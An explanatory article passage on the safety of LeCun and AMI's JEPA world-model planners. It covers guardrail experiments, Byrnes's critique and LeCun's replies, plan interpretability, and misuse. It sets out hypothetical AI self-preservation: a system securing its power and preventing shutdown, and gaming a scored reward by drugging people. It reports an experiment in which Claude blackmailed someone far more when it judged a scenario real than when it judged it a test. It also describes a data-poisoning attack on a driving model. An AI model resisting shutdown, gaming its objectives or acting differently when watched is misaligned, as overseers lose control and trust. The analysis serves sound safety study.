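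In simulation, the full system's task completion rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of a version with only the veto program, and the share of collisions it failed to predict fell from 21% to 14%. That miss rate would be far too high if the learned model were the only protection. The veto program can also fail, because an unexpected load or a blind spot in the sensors can make its description of the scene wrong.

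Nobody has tested guardrails on a capable, general-purpose system of the kind AMI wants to build. The systems in these experiments park vehicles, move objects or pour rice, and AMI's H-JEPA has no guardrail cost. The results are good evidence for putting separate hard limits on robots, at least where engineers can state the danger as a distance, angle or temperature. We can infer very little from them about a system that can plan for days and find strategies its designers never considered.

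### Byrnes's critique

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, considered that more capable kind of system. He focused on the intrinsic cost, the built-in drives of the 2022 design, such as hunger, curiosity and empathy. His argument runs as follows:

1. Some of these drives work against human control. If a low battery is costly and people might refuse to recharge the robot, a plan that secures its own power supply has a lower expected cost.
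2. Removing hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't solve this. Almost any long-term goal, even designing a better solar cell, is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, gains resources and prevents people from changing its goal. AI safety researchers call this **instrumental convergence**.
3. The system therefore needs other costs that make it care about people or accept their control. LeCun's paper mentions a few, such as enjoying praise and finding human pain unpleasant, but doesn't explain how to build them.
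4. An obvious method would probably fail. People could score video frames for joy, praise and pain, and a network trained on those scores could become part of the intrinsic cost. A system could then get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin drips while they thanked it.
5. The scoring network and the critic would both have to judge situations unlike any in their training. The planner, meanwhile, would be searching for plans that they rate too favourably.

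Byrnes concludes that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would give strong reason to expect a highly capable system to be controllable or care about people. He thinks other work on the design should stop until someone works out how.

One commenter objected that the cost module receives the world model's representations instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the scoring network generalize, but people would then have to label internal states that they can't read. He added that the representations change as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed.

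This second problem is serious for JEPAs. As explained earlier, even an ideal encoder's representation is determined only up to a rotation. If further training rotates or distorts the representation, a fixed formula that used to measure the distance to a person will measure something else. Engineers could retrain the readout each time, but then the cost function would no longer be fixed.

A more sympathetic reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), discusses adding an "altruism controller" to LeCun's 2022 design, not to AMI's later model. The reply concedes that the modified system would not be provably safe, but says the same of training on human feedback. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it is far from showing that the system would be safe by construction.

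The critique applies only partly to AMI's current work. People now supply the goals, so hunger and curiosity matter less, and a planner that looks a few seconds ahead gains nothing by acquiring resources. Instrumental convergence would matter if AMI achieved its long-term aim. If a system ran a factory for several months, a plan that prevented people from switching the system off could easily have a lower task cost, so the guardrails would have to rule out such plans.

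### LeCun's replies

LeCun does not appear to have answered Byrnes directly. His most specific public reply to such worries came in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal to build AI that can act only to achieve goals people have set, and only within guardrails. TechSpot reports that he named empathy and submission to humans as the two essential guardrails.

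LeCun also wanted many simple rules, such as one against swinging an arm near people, "especially if you're holding a kitchen knife" (quoted in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*).

Engineers could probably turn the knife rule into a cost based on the arm's speed, its distance from people and what it is holding. Nobody has shown how to do the same for empathy or submission, and this was Byrnes's main objection in 2023. LeCun compares guardrails to the instincts that evolution gave people and animals. That suggests a solution may exist, but designers would still need to work out how to write such costs.

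LeCun has also argued that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. This may well be true, but instrumental convergence doesn't require such a drive, only that control over resources be useful for some other goal.

LeCun compares AI safety to aircraft safety, which engineers achieved through careful design and regulation. This is a sensible model, but aircraft engineers can test a wing until it breaks and learn from decades of accident reports. Guardrails for highly capable AI have no such record, and unlike a wing, the AI could search for gaps in its own safety rules.

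Many of LeCun's other remarks concern who should control AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, covered in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he compared people who want to block AI as too dangerous with those who resisted the printing press. He told Manyika that scientists will still be the "boss" of AI assistants smarter than they are, a claim that assumes the control problem has been solved.

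### Can people read the plan?

People can check an LLM's written reasoning for signs of trouble, whereas a JEPA planner leaves a list of actions, some cost-function values and a chain of predicted representations, each possibly hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, calls such systems inherently opaque. If one fails, investigators may have only the consequences to examine and can't easily trace what information the encoder discarded.

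Engineers would have some ways to inspect a system built this way. They can record each guardrail cost separately and see which guardrail a plan came close to violating. They can also train probes or decoders on the representations, or find the real image closest to each predicted state. JEPA-Shield turns its predictions into a path that a person can draw on a map. Byrnes also sees some advantage in having a separate world model and critic, because researchers at least know where each is and what it is for.

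All of these tools have limits, however. A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect, and a decoder may add plausible details that the representation doesn't contain. According to Tran, Nabla, AMI's healthcare partner, expects world models to provide a clear audit trail for medical regulators. Neither company has publicly demonstrated one.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable safeguard, so the advantage it gives LLMs is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier LLMs increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

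### Misuse and regulation

Tran's report, which the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published in July 2026, covers both generative world models and JEPAs. It names three main security risks:

- States with little testing experience could use world models to develop advanced weapons with fewer physical tests.
- Drones could find their way without GPS, which would make jamming less effective.
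- Attackers could use models trained on industrial data to work out how to cause a particular kind of physical damage to a plant.

These are forecasts, and Tran acknowledges that weapons developers would still need real tests. The industrial risk is closest to AMI's business, since a model that can predict how a chemical plant responds to changes could also help someone find a change that causes harm.

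Guardrails offer little protection against deliberate misuse, because whoever runs the system can change its cost function. If AMI keeps its promise of open source, such changes will be harder to prevent, because anyone with the code and weights could remove a guardrail or reverse its sign.

Tran also warns about corrupted training data. In one experiment, attackers altered the inputs to a generative driving model so that its videos contained errors such as missing vehicles. Evaluators judged up to 55% of the targeted attacks successful, and a driving system trained on the corrupted videos planned about 20% worse. A JEPA's guardrails would also depend on their training data, though the experiment didn't involve a JEPA.

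Another concern is that a system with a better model of the world may be better at recognizing when it is being tested. Tran cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude blackmailed someone 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the scenario was real, but 6.5% when it concluded that it was being evaluated. Today's JEPA planners are far too limited for this to be a practical problem.

US rules only partly cover world models. The government's risk guidelines for generative AI mainly address LLMs. The Pentagon's testing manual covers finished systems but doesn't require checks of the simulated worlds those systems were trained in. Aviation, medical and nuclear regulators each cover their own field. Tran suggests that if some failures appear only after deployment, regulators may have to rely more on recalls, legal liability and monitors that can intervene in a running system. The shields in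 the parking and robot experiments are early versions of such monitors.
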